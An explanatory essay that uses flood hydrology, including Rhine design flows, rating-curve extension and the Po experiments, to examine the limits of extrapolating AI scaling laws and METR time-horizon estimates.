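# Extrapolating AI scaling trends beyond the observed range: lessons from flood hydrology

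## What is being extrapolated, in rivers and in AI

Extrapolation means estimating a value outside the range of the observations used to make the estimate. Flood hydrologists have long depended on it because the floods that matter most to dike builders are larger than any yet measured. AI developers and forecasters now do something similar when they fit curves to small training runs and extend them to large ones, or fit trends to past models and extend them to future dates. The two practices are similar enough that flood extrapolation, whose failures are well documented, can help in judging AI extrapolation.

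The Rhine enters the Netherlands at Lobith, and the design of the dikes downstream depends on how much water could arrive there. For years Dutch engineers used a figure of 16,000 cubic metres per second (m³/s), their estimate of the flow that occurs on average once in 1,250 years. The largest flow ever measured at Lobith is 12,600 m³/s, in 1926, according to *Decreasing uncertainty in flood frequency analyses by including historic flood events* (Bomers, Schielen and Hulscher, 2019). *Bijlage 2 rapportage piekafvoer bij Lobith*, a Dutch government annex, explains that engineers arrived at 16,000 by fitting a curve to the peak flows since 1901 and extending it. The river works that followed this estimate were meant to raise the Rhine's safe capacity from 15,000 to 16,000 m³/s, according to the Delta Programme's *What about the 18000 m3 river discharge*.

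In spring 2026 Marin, a team that develops language models in the open, began to train a model with 129 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a budget of 10²³ arithmetic operations. Liang (2026) reports in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team registered a forecast of 2.252 for the model's final prediction error before launching the run, and that the finished model did slightly better. The team had to commit the computing time while that figure was still only an extrapolation. Much larger sums rest on looser extrapolations. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) put the largest technology firms' spending on AI infrastructure at more than $300 billion a year and read it as an implicit forecast of what AI will be able to do.

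### Terms

Stage is the height of a river's surface above a fixed reference level. Discharge is the volume of water that passes a point per second. Stage is easy to record continuously, but measuring discharge requires instruments in the water, so hydrologists do it only occasionally. A gauging is one such measurement paired with the stage at that moment. Hydrologists fit a rating curve through the gaugings, usually a power law in the water's height above a zero level, and use it to convert any stage into a discharge. The return period of a flood is the inverse of the probability that a larger flood occurs in a given year. A 1,250-year flood therefore has a 1 in 1,250 chance of being exceeded every year, including the year after one has happened.

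In AI, loss is a model's average prediction error on text held out from its training, so lower is better. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to a model's size, training data or training compute, typically as a power law in which loss falls towards a floor as these increase. Scaling laws are attractive, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), because researchers can study small models cheaply and extrapolate the results to large ones.

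Users can learn little from loss alone, so developers also run benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of exam questions in 57 subjects. The evaluation group METR uses a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human needs to do the task.

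### Four tasks

People use "extrapolation" for several tasks that can go wrong in different ways. The table pairs each river task with its nearest counterpart in AI.

| Task | In rivers | In AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a quantity through a conversion curve | Discharge from stage | Benchmark scores or useful work from loss |
| Extending a curve to larger scale | Rating curve above the highest gauging | Scaling law beyond the largest run in the fit |
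| Estimating events rarer than any recorded | The 1,250-year flood from about a century of peaks | Failures too rare to appear in testing |
| Extending a trend through time | Peak flows in 2100 | Time horizons of future models |

A conversion curve adds error even without extrapolation. The flows at Lobith for 1772 to 1900 were reconstructed from water levels, and Bomers and colleagues put their uncertainty at about 12 percent, compared with 5 percent for the measurements since 2000. Marin needs a similar conversion to get from loss to benchmark scores. *About Delphi*, which covers an earlier family of Marin's models, describes a two-step regression for this.

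Extrapolation in AI has so far worked best when extending trends to larger scale. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law for particle-physics models to runs of at most 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, then compared the law's predictions with the results of five later models trained with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error was 0.66 percent.

Rare events are harder in both fields because the record may contain nothing like them. In 2021 a flood on the Ahr, a German tributary of the Rhine, far exceeded the official hazard estimates. *Fluvial deposits of the Ahr River reveal recurring high magnitude flood* reports that those estimates drew only on a short instrumental record and left out older floods known from written sources. An AI developer has a comparable problem if ten thousand test prompts produce no dangerous answer but the public will send a billion.

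Some extrapolations extend a trend through time. The Delta Programme expects climate change to cause flows of between 17,000 and 22,000 m³/s or more in the Rhine towards the Netherlands in 2100, before subtracting any water lost to flooding in Germany. The AI equivalent is a trend line fitted to the time horizons of successive models.

In practice, one forecast often combines several of these tasks. Until 1950, observers at Lobith timed floating sticks on the water's surface and extrapolated from surface speed to the whole flow, with an uncertainty of about 10 percent. Hydrologists then added those flows to the list of annual peaks, fitted the statistical curve to the peaks, and added an allowance for climate. An AI forecast can similarly extrapolate from compute to loss, from loss to benchmark scores, and from scores to useful work. In both cases, a small error in one step doesn't guarantee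 a small error in the final forecast.

### Doubt about the constants and doubt about the formula

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about a formula's constants, assuming the formula itself is right. Statisticians have good methods for representing it with an error band, but the usual band leaves out structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the formula has the right form outside the range of the data.

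Bomers and colleagues fitted a standard extreme-value distribution to the Rhine's annual peak flows from 1901 to 2018. They estimated the 1,250-year flood at 14,215 m³/s, with a 95 percent interval from 10,594 to 20,685. The interval is very wide, even though it leaves out any uncertainty about the form of the distribution. Its upper end also seems to be more than the river can deliver. ENW's *Is there a maximum discharge for the Rhine at Lobith?* (2017), a memo from the Dutch expertise network on flood safety, calculates that the dikes just upstream begin to overflow at about 16,500 m³/s, and that no more than about 17,500 can reach Lobith. The government annex, which allows for emergency measures such as sandbags, puts the limit at 18,500. The peaks since 1901 could hardly have revealed this limit, because none of them came near it.

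This is why a good fit inside the observed range tests only the formula's constants. Each observation narrows the set of constants that could have produced it, but many different formulas can pass equally close to the same points and diverge beyond them. Although a bad fit can reveal that a formula is wrong, no fit inside the range can establish that the formula will hold outside it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats systematic residuals, errors that follow a pattern rather than varying randomly, as a possible sign of a missed change of regime. Their absence is weaker evidence that there is no such change, because the change may lie beyond the last data point.

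*Skaling* (2026) shows how much the choice of formula can matter in AI. It fitted several scaling laws to the same inexpensive training runs and used each to predict 112 expensive ones. Its new formula had an average error of 0.60 percent. The error of the Chinchilla law, a widely used formula that adds separate terms for model size and data, was 3.9 times as large. The Chinchilla law's constants had already been fitted to the same runs, so refitting them could not have closed the gap.

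Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, state the same limit on forecast bands. Their band for the loss of a larger run widens with distance from the pilot runs, but it assumes that the power law and its floor are correct. A change in the training method or the data can alter the curve itself.

Physical models also have structural uncertainty. For return periods above 1,000 years, *Generator of Rainfall and Discharge Extremes for the Rhine* (2023) gives flows roughly 5 to 15 percent lower than the official 2017 values. The reduction came from a new weather generator and a new hydraulic model of the river.

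### Extrapolation distance

When extrapolating in scale, the extrapolation distance is the ratio of the target value to the largest value observed. Marin used its smaller Delphi models to forecast the loss of a run of 10²³ operations, a distance of 300, and came within 0.2 percent. Zhao and Ren point out that the effect of uncertainty about a power law's exponent grows with the logarithm of this distance. If a curve has the right value at the largest pilot run but its exponent is off by 0.01, its forecast of the excess loss (the part above the floor) is off by about 6 percent at a distance of 300.

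For a trend, the distance extrapolated is the time beyond the last observation. METR's time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues extended that trend and projected that agents could carry out weeklong projects by the late 2020s. They noted that this could happen as early as late 2026 or early 2027 if the faster growth in the most recent data persisted. Even at the slower rate, extrapolating three years ahead covers about five doublings, a more than thirtyfold increase.

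Extrapolation distances measured in different variables can't be compared directly. The Dutch design flow of 16,000 m³/s is only 1.27 times the largest measured flow, compared with Marin's factor of 300. In return period, however, the Dutch extrapolation goes from 118 years of data to 1,250 years, a factor of more than ten. The flow ratio is much smaller because extreme flows rise slowly as they become rarer. In the fit by Bomers and colleagues to the measurements since 1901, the 1,000-year flood is only about one and a half times the 10-year flood.

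### Limits of the comparison

Three differences limit what rivers can teach about AI, and they do not all favour the hydrologist.

Water is conserved, so whatever enters a stretch of river must flow out, stay there or spill over the side. With a survey of the dikes, engineers can work out an upper limit on the flow, even if that limit doesn't appear in any flood record. The calculation still requires care. GRADE, the Dutch system that simulates 50,000 years of rainfall and routes the water down the Rhine, did not produce an upper limit at Lobith. ENW found that at one place near the border the model let water escape over only 200 metres of dike, whereas a real flood of that size would pour over a much longer stretch. AI forecasters have no comparable physics. Loss does have a floor, since no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody can measure it directly. Forecasters usually estimate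 it from the same training runs they use to fit the rest of the curve, and an error in the floor can distort the exponent too.

Lobith and many other rivers yield a new annual peak each year, so hydrologists can compare their stated flood frequencies with what happens. The rarest floods, however, would need far longer records. Bomers and colleagues cite an estimate that pinning down a 10,000-year flood would take at least 100,000 years of data. AI has only a single history. Sarma and colleagues note that there are no resolved forecasts for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, because it is a one-time event that had not occurred when they wrote. This difference matters most for trends through time. For extrapolations in scale, AI researchers are arguably better off than hydrologists, because they can pay for a larger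 training run and check the prediction, while hydrologists cannot produce a 1,250-year flood to check theirs.

AI developers also react to forecasts, and their reactions change the trend. Sarma and colleagues cite the precedent of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a planning baseline, and Gordon Moore came to call it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". An optimistic AI forecast can likewise attract money and talent that help to make it true, while an alarming one can lead to regulation. Forecasts do not affect rain, but they can affect rivers, because people raise dikes in response to flood estimates. Higher dikes along the German Rhine now keep water in the river that would once have spilled out before Lobith. Hydrologists can partly correct for this by simulating old floods in the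 modern river, as Bomers and colleagues did with twelve floods from before 1772. Nobody can similarly rerun the last few years of AI development without the forecasts that helped to finance it.

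## Extending a river's stage-discharge curve above the highest measurement

Hydrologists read most flood discharges off a rating curve. This is fairly safe for a modest flood, because someone has gauged the river at a similar stage. The largest floods tend to rise well above the highest gauging, so their discharges come from a part of the curve where there are no measurements. Yet those floods have the most influence on the design flood, the flood that a dike or bridge must withstand.

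The gap has practical causes. *CFD modeling as part of a hybrid modeling case study* (2019), which concerns a mountain river in Norway, notes that flood water usually moves too fast to measure safely and that crews have trouble reaching remote catchments in time for the peak. *A Comparison of Methods for Streamflow Uncertainty Estimation* (Kiang, Gazoorian and colleagues, 2018) describes similar problems elsewhere. Peak flows on the Mahurangi, a small river in New Zealand, typically last only a few hours. The Isère at Grenoble has a cableway for measuring high flows, but fast water and floating debris still make accurate measurement very difficult.

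### Working out a peak after the flood

If nobody measured a flood's peak discharge, hydrologists can reconstruct it after the water has gone down. *General field and office procedures for indirect discharge measurements* (Benson and Dalrymple, 1967) sets out the procedure for the US Geological Survey (USGS). A crew looks for high-water marks, such as lines of debris on the banks, and surveys their elevations and the shape of the channel. A hydraulic equation then gives the discharge.

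In the slope-area method, the subject of USGS's *Measurement of peak discharge by the slope-area method* (1968), that equation is Manning's, a nineteenth-century formula for the average speed of water in an open channel:

V = R^(2/3) × S^(1/2) / n

S is the slope of the water surface. R, the hydraulic radius, is the cross-sectional area of the flow, A, divided by the length of bed and bank that the water touches. The roughness coefficient n is low for smooth concrete and high for a wooded floodplain. Multiplying the speed V by A gives the discharge.

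The area is the easiest to measure, although the bed may have changed between the flood's peak and the survey. The slope is harder. If it is 0.001, the surface falls only 10 centimetres over a 100-metre reach, and an error of 2 centimetres in the high-water marks changes the discharge by about 10 percent. Hydrologists choose a roughness value by inspecting the channel, and Riggs (1976), in *A simplified slope-area method for estimating flood discharges in natural channels*, thought the reliability of the result depended largely on that choice. Choosing 0.030 instead of 0.035 raises the discharge by 17 percent. Riggs proposed omitting the roughness coefficient, since roughness and slope are related in natural channels, and found the results about as accurate without it.

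A reconstructed peak is therefore calculated partly from a guess. It is still useful, because the high-water marks come from a flood far larger than any the crews have gauged. But a hydrologist who adjusts the top of a rating curve to pass through that peak also builds the guess into the curve.

### Where the formula comes from

Most rating curves have the form

Q = C(h − h₀)^b

where Q is discharge, h is stage, h₀ is the stage at which flow stops, and C and b are constants. Hydrologists can fit all three constants to gaugings, but for simple channels they can also derive them from Manning's equation.

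Take a channel with a flat bed, vertical banks, width w and water depth d = h − h₀. Its cross-sectional area is wd, and the water touches a length w + 2d of bed and bank. If the channel is much wider than it is deep, w + 2d is close to w, which makes R close to d. The discharge is then

Q = A × V = wd × d^(2/3) × S^(1/2) / n = (w × S^(1/2) / n) × (h − h₀)^(5/3)

So b is 5/3. The area contributes 1 to the exponent, and the speed contributes 2/3 because deeper water flows faster. C is the width times the square root of the slope, divided by the roughness.

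Ramsbottom and Whitlow (2003) note in *Extension of Rating Curves at Gauging Stations*, a manual for Britain's Environment Agency, that the constants have these physical meanings. If weeds grow in a channel, C should fall while h₀ and b stay the same. A program that adjusts all three freely may fit the gaugings just as well with constants that no longer describe the river. This does little harm within the gauged range, but it can cause errors when someone extends the curve.

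The derivation applies only while the same physical feature, called the control, fixes the relation between stage and discharge. At a weir with a level crest, the control is the weir and the exponent is 3/2. As the river rises, water downstream can back up until it slows the flow over the crest, and the weir is then said to be drowned. On a Crump weir, a standard British type, this starts when the downstream water's height above the crest reaches about 75 percent of the upstream water's. At higher stages, the weir hardly affects the flow and the channel becomes the control. Once the river overflows its banks, the floodplain carries water too.

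Each change of control requires new constants, so hydrologists often build a rating curve from several segments. The direction of the error depends on which change they miss. Extending a weir formula past the stage at which the weir drowns overestimates the discharge, whereas extending a channel formula past the top of the banks underestimates it.

### A perfect fit that is 26 percent too low

Suppose a river runs in a channel 40 metres wide, with a slope of 0.001 and a roughness of 0.035. If h is the height above the bed, h₀ is zero and C is 40 × 0.0316 / 0.035, or 36.1. The rating curve is

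Q = 36.1 h^(5/3)

Crews have gauged the river many times at stages up to 3 metres. Suppose, as a best case, that every gauging is exact, so the fit recovers both constants without error.

The banks are 4 metres high, and beyond them lies a floodplain 200 metres wide with a roughness of 0.08. By the same formula, the floodplain carries 79.1(h − 4)^(5/3) once the water is above 4 metres. The table compares the extended curve with the true flow. Both ignore friction on the banks.

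| Stage | Extended curve | Channel plus floodplain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m (highest gauging) | 226 m³/s | 226 m³/s | none |
| 4 m (top of banks) | 364 m³/s | 364 m³/s | none |
| 4.5 m | 443 m³/s | 468 m³/s | 5% |
| 5 m | 528 m³/s | 607 m³/s | 13% |
| 6 m | 716 m³/s | 967 m³/s | 26% |

At 6 metres, only twice the highest gauged stage, the extended curve underestimates discharge by 251 m³/s. The residuals are all zero, so the usual error band would have no width, and more gaugings below 4 metres would not change that.

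Even a gauging slightly above the banks might not reveal the floodplain's effect. At 4.5 metres, half a metre over the banks, the floodplain adds about 5 percent to the flow. Di Baldassarre and Montanari (2009), in *Uncertainty in river discharge observations*, calculate that a single careful gauging also has an uncertainty of about 5 percent. A crew could therefore attribute the extra flow to measurement error.

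### Errors on the Po

The example is artificial, but Di Baldassarre and Montanari ran a very similar test using the shape of a real river. They built a hydraulic model of 330 kilometres of the Po in northern Italy from 275 surveyed cross-sections, and adjusted its roughness until it reproduced the water levels of a major flood in October 2000. Along this stretch, the Po has a main channel 200 to 500 metres wide and floodplains of 1 to 3 kilometres.

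They then treated the model's output as the river's true behavior. At each of 17 cross-sections, they computed the stage at 11 discharges between 1,000 and 6,000 m³/s, the range crews can ordinarily gauge. They fitted rating curves to those points and extended them to 12,000 m³/s, roughly a 100-year flood. They then compared the extended curves with the model's values.

The power law had an average error of 1.7 percent within the fitted range, at the 95 percent confidence level, and 13.8 percent beyond it. A cubic polynomial did slightly better, at 1.2 and 11.5 percent. The polynomial's average error rose from 0.1 percent at 6,000 m³/s to 4.7 percent at 8,000, 14.4 percent at 10,000 and 26 percent at 12,000. The 26 percent figure matches the worked example by coincidence. However, both extrapolations reached only about twice the highest value in the fit, measured in stage in the example and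 in discharge on the Po.

The points came from a simulation and had no measurement error, so these figures reflect the choice of formula and the limited range of the data. The test also assumes that the riverbed never moves, which leaves out one of the largest sources of error on rivers that carry a lot of sediment.

Two other effects widened the uncertainty. During a flood, the river carries more water at the same stage while rising than while falling, and vegetation on the floodplain changes with the season. When Di Baldassarre and Montanari added these effects and the error of the gaugings themselves, the total uncertainty ranged from 6.2 percent at 1,000 m³/s to 42.8 percent at 12,000 m³/s. They deliberately assumed that errors in the rating curve never cancel, so these totals are on the cautious side. At the highest flows, extrapolation accounts for most of the total uncertainty.

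The Po is not an unusually bad case. *CFD modeling as part of a hybrid modeling case study* reports that Petersen-Øverleir and colleagues assessed 581 Norwegian gauging stations in 2008 and found high-flow uncertainties above 40 percent at about a quarter of them.

### Ways to extend the curve

The easiest method is to extend the existing curve upwards. If a hydrologist plots discharge against h − h₀ on logarithmic axes, a power law becomes a straight line, which can be extended with a ruler. This logarithmic extension assumes that the control stays the same. Ramsbottom and Whitlow expect errors within about 10 percent when an extension stays within the conditions that suit its method. But they advise against drawing the line by hand, which can produce very large errors, and prefer to apply the equation of the curve's top segment. The international standard allows the logarithmic method only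 up to about 1.5 times the highest measured discharge.

In the worked example, both versions give 716 m³/s at 6 metres, so neither corrects for a change of control. Fenton (2018), in *Generating stream rating information from data*, objects to the straight line even where the control does not change. He argues that there is generally no reason for any part of a rating curve to follow a power function, and that hydrologists use power functions because of oversimplified hydraulics.

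Slope-conveyance methods use the shape of the ground above the highest gauged stage, which the gaugings don't record. The conveyance of a cross-section is A × R^(2/3) / n, where A is the flow area, R is the hydraulic radius and n is Manning's roughness coefficient. Multiplying conveyance by the square root of the slope gives the discharge. In the simplest version, hydrologists compute A × R^(2/3) from a survey, plot the gauged discharges against it, and extend the line through them. They assume that slope and roughness stay the same at higher stages, although roughness usually falls as a river gets deeper.

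This version fails when the river rises above its banks. In the example, a river at 4.1 metres has spread a thin sheet of water over 200 metres of floodplain. The cross-sectional area has barely grown, but the length of ground in contact with the water has increased from about 40 metres to 240, so the hydraulic radius drops sharply. If the river is treated as a single channel with a roughness of 0.035, its calculated discharge falls from 364 m³/s at 4 metres to about 139 m³/s at 4.1 metres, which cannot happen in a real river.

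Hydrologists usually correct this with the divided channel method. They split the cross-section with vertical lines at the banks, apply Manning's equation to the channel and the floodplain separately, and add the results. They still have to guess the floodplain's roughness, but the error from a wrong guess can be fairly small. Di Baldassarre and Montanari cite a textbook range of about 0.08 to 0.12 for floodplains like the Po's. If a hydrologist chose 0.12 in the example, where the true value is 0.08, the estimate at 6 metres would be 883 m³/s. That is 9 percent too low, compared with 26 percent for the perfectly fitted curve that left out the floodplain.

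The divided channel method can also fail on real floodplains. It ignores the drag between fast water in the channel and slow water beside it, which matters most when the water on the floodplain is shallow. Ramsbottom and Whitlow advise against using the method on meandering rivers, or where the channel crosses the floodplain at an angle. A survey only at the gauge can miss a low bank upstream, where water leaves the river and passes the station unmeasured.

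A hydraulic model covers a longer stretch of river. Engineers enter the surveyed channel, floodplains and structures into a program that solves the equations of flow, adjust the roughness to match floods with known levels, and then simulate discharges that nobody has measured. *Extrapolation of rating curves by hydraulic modelling* (Lang, Pobanz and colleagues, 2010) applies this method to eight Mediterranean catchments and uses a sensitivity analysis to obtain an envelope for the stage-discharge relation, which gives a range of discharges for a given stage.

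Modelling can still fail if the model leaves out something that matters only in a large flood. One-dimensional models assume that the water level and speed are the same right across the river. Two-dimensional models drop that assumption but ignore vertical motion. At Eggafossen, the Norwegian station in the 2019 case study, neither simplification was safe. The researchers built a 1:17.5 scale model and a three-dimensional computer model, and ran both up to 650 m³/s. Above about 100 m³/s, less than half the average yearly flood, a rock outcrop disturbed the water where the station measures stage. Extending the old curve could not have fixed this, because the stage reading itself had become unreliable. The researchers found a better measuring point and produced a high-flow curve for it.

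A model of that kind requires specialist skill and costs more than the simple methods. Ramsbottom and Whitlow put the external cost of two- and three-dimensional modelling at £12,000 to £40,000 per station in 2002, and that of the simple methods at £3,000 or less. They rate the risk of an inaccurate result as high for all the simple methods, medium for one- and two-dimensional models, and low for three-dimensional models.

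### Putting the floodplain into the prior

The remaining approach combines gaugings with hydraulic knowledge in a single statistical fit. BaRatin (Le Coz et al., 2014), a prominent example, uses Bayesian inference, which starts from a probability distribution for each unknown constant (the prior) and updates it with data.

In *Bayesian analysis of rating curves and their uncertainties*, the user sets hydraulic priors and then reviews the gaugings before fitting the curve. To set the priors, the user lists the controls at the station and the range of stages over which each one operates. Each control has its own power law, and the user gives each constant a plausible range based on a survey. The program then draws a large sample of curves compatible with both the priors and the gaugings. The spread of these curves at any stage is the uncertainty of the discharge.

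In the worked example, a user would list the channel and the floodplain. The gaugings up to 3 metres would determine the channel's constants almost exactly, but they contain no information about the floodplain, so the fit would leave its prior unchanged. Suppose the user knows the floodplain's width, height and slope, but knows only that its roughness is between 0.05 and 0.15, the range that Di Baldassarre and Montanari allowed when calibrating their model. The discharge at 6 metres would then lie between about 850 and 1,118 m³/s. This range is wide, but it includes the true value of 967 m³/s, which the error band around the simple power law does not.

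The method accounts only for changes of control that the user has thought of. If the user leaves out the floodplain, BaRatin will return a narrow band around 716 m³/s, as any other fit would. A site survey in dry weather guards against that mistake, but scaling laws have no obvious equivalent. Standard BaRatin also assumes that the relation between stage and discharge stays the same throughout the gaugings, so the user has to start again if a flood reshapes the bed.

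### Seven methods on three rivers

The Po experiment had a known right answer, which real stations lack. Kiang and colleagues instead examined how far experts would disagree if they all had the same data. Research groups applied seven methods for estimating rating-curve uncertainty, including BaRatin, to three stations. Each group received the same stage records, gaugings, official rating curves and site descriptions, and the organisers asked them not to look for more.

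On the Isère, where a single stable channel is the control at all stages, the methods produced very similar curves. At the median stage, their discharges ranged only from 147 to 150 m³/s. Even there, their uncertainty estimates differed, with the full width of the 95 percent interval ranging from 3 to 17 percent of the discharge.

The Mahurangi was the main test of extrapolation, because its highest gauging is at a stage of about 2.6 metres but the river has reached 4.2 metres. On the official curve, discharge rises from 69 m³/s to nearly 200 m³/s between those stages. At 2.6 metres, the methods that gave results put the discharge between 57 and 67 m³/s, with uncertainty intervals 27 to 52 percent wide. Two methods gave no estimates for the highest stages because they rely entirely on gaugings. At 4.08 metres, the other five put the discharge between 126 and 195 m³/s, with intervals 41 to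 202 percent wide. Together, those intervals spanned 49 to 412 m³/s.

Kiang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to differences in the hydraulic knowledge each method uses. BaRatin relies on the user's description of the controls, which narrows the range. A Norwegian method infers the number of segments from the data, and its estimates became far less certain above the top gaugings. Counting more sources of error did not consistently produce wider intervals, so users can't judge how thorough a method is by the width of its intervals.

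The narrower interval isn't necessarily the better one, because nobody knows the Mahurangi's true discharge at 4.08 metres. The comparison shows how much the results differ, but not which is right. BaRatin's narrow interval is justified only if the user described the controls correctly. The third station, on the Taf in Wales, shows why that description matters. Crews there have gauged the river above its banks, which is rare, and the gaugings bend sharply at bank level. Kiang and colleagues warn that at stations without such measurements, estimates for high flows may be significantly biased.

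### One error shared by every large flood

A station has one rating curve at a time, so an error in its upper part affects every large flood discharge estimated from it. Kuczera (1996) modelled this in *Correlated rating curve error in flood frequency inference*. He wrote that extending a curve can introduce a systematic or highly correlated error. The well-measured part of the curve limits this error just above the gaugings, but it grows from there. He was referring to logarithmic extension, slope-conveyance and fits to reconstructed peaks, so several of the usual remedies can introduce the same kind of error.

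Shared errors are worse than independent ones because they do not average out. If the discharge estimates for 25 large floods each had an independent error of 20 percent, their average would be off by about 4 percent. If they all had the same 20 percent error, the average would be off by 20 percent, however many floods were included.

The extended curve also understates the differences between large floods. In the worked example, it underestimates the discharge of a 4.5-metre flood by 5 percent and that of a 6-metre flood by 26 percent. The larger flood's discharge is 2.1 times that of the smaller one, but only 1.6 times in the record. Hydrologists who fit a statistical distribution to such a record will conclude that extreme floods increase more slowly with rarity than they do. When they extend the distribution to the design flood, they carry the error further.

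Kuczera tested how correlated rating errors affect estimates of the size of rare floods by adding such errors to artificial flood records drawn from a known distribution. The errors made the estimates substantially worse, and in some cases massively worse. Estimators that allowed for the rating error did not consistently outperform those that ignored it, although they tended to do better as the error became more important. Knowing that a shared error may exist helps only partly when the record contains little evidence of its size or direction.

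Montanari, Laio and Di Baldassarre (2012) reached a similar conclusion from the annual peaks of the Po at Pontelagoscuro. They found that errors in the flood data can add significantly to the uncertainty of the design flood, especially when the rating curve's errors are systematic.

If engineers need only a water level at the gauge, they can convert the design discharge back into a stage with the same faulty curve, and the two errors largely offset each other. The errors don't offset when engineers use the discharge elsewhere, for example to set the height of dikes downstream or the width of a bridge opening, because an opening sized for 716 m³/s will not safely pass 967 m³/s.

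A longer record does not solve the problem either. Adding old floods to a short record normally narrows the uncertainty of the design flood, but the discharges of those floods also depend on an extended rating curve. When Lang and colleagues included a common error in the curve at two of their catchments, which had historical flood data from 1741 to 2004, the estimates of rare floods shifted. They concluded that ignoring such errors can make the gain in precision look larger than it is.

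## Checking AI scores near the top of a benchmark's range

A time horizon, like most flood peaks, is read from a fitted curve. Evaluators observe only whether a model passed or failed each task in a test suite, then use the curve to convert those results into a task length. The time horizons of the strongest models come from the part of the curve with the fewest tasks, just as the largest floods fall where a rating curve has the fewest gaugings. Any error in the curve carries over into the trend that forecasters later extend.

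### From task results to a time horizon

The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. One very slow attempt affects a geometric mean less than it would an ordinary average. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

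Each model then attempts every task several times. A sensitivity study that METR published in March 2026 gives the curve that turns the results into a horizon. If t is the length of a task, the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit chooses h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. The other constant, β, controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate:

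t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80 percent, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so the horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR put h at 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The model's 80 percent horizon was only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With those values, most of the lower half of the curve is extrapolation. The curve gives a 37 percent chance of success at 30 hours, which is longer than any task in the suite, and doesn't fall to 20 percent until about 120 hours.

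Two constants are too few to fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. METR (2026) acknowledges that a model's 80 percent horizon can fall because the model has improved at tasks it usually fails. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, including the part for short tasks. The 80 percent horizons are more disputed than the 50 percent ones. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, considers them wrong by an order of magnitude.

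### Few tasks at the top

The suite in use in March had about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours. Only 31 were 8 hours or longer. METR had timed people on just 5 of those, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, quotes a 95 percent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the model had nearly exhausted the test. Of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time. Those successes are good evidence against a horizon of two or three hours, but the model failed too few tasks to rule out a very long one. The upper end of the interval is more than twice the length of the longest task. Similarly, when a river rises over the top of a gauge board, observers know only that the flood was higher than the board.

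METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. That limit is about half the length of METR's longest tasks. It is stricter than the hydrologists' rule for logarithmic extension, which goes up to about 1.5 times the highest measured discharge. The stricter limit makes sense because a single gauging can fix one point on a rating curve, whereas estimating a success rate requires many tasks of similar length.

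Repeated attempts at the same task mostly have the same result. In Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), 83 percent of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures. If attempts were independent, the figure would be about 60 percent. Eight attempts at one 20-hour task therefore give evaluators much less information than single attempts at eight different ones.

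The March study reanalysed the Opus 4.6 results in several ways, all defensible except the artificial test in the second row. The same-slope figure below is worked back from a noise-corrected value in the study.

| Analysis | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Same slope β for every model | about 8 h 20 min |
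| Correction for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row counts successes the model didn't achieve, yet the model's horizon falls by a quarter. This happens because the logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, which Opus 4.6 occasionally fails. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Results on tasks of a few minutes therefore help to determine a horizon of many hours. Similarly, if hydrologists fit one power law to all their gaugings, measurements at low water can tilt the top of the curve, which is one reason to fit separate segments.

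Across the reasonable curves METR tried, the 50 percent horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80 percent horizon by a factor of 2. METR compared the curves by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, which is some reason to prefer the estimate of 8 hours to the one of 12. But the left-out tasks were no longer than the rest of the suite, so the comparison cannot show which curve is right for longer tasks.

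The drop on private tasks has a different cause. METR has published 34 of the tasks, and removing them changes most models' horizons by only 5 to 10 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40 percent, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning research tasks. Opus 4.6 passed every attempt at one of these tasks, which the previous model, Opus 4.5, had always failed. Training on the published tasks could produce the same pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't done so, and METR found that Opus 4.6 is generally strong at this type of work. More likely, the estimate fell so far because a handful of tasks can move it by hours.

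Task lengths are uncertain too. METR calculates that 80 percent of individual human completion times fall within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80 percent of estimated lengths fall within a factor of 4. With that much noise, the longest listed lengths tend to be overestimates, which raises the horizons of models that can do those tasks. To correct for this, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizon changed, and extended that relation back to zero noise. This correction is also an extrapolation, and METR cannot rule out a true reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60 percent. A simpler check, capping every task at 8 hours, lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15 percent.

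With private tasks and the noise correction, the estimate is less than half the published figure and only just inside the interval that Cotra quotes. That interval comes from resampling the tasks and attempts. It doesn't account for uncertainty about the curve or the task lengths, although here it is wide enough to cover most of both.

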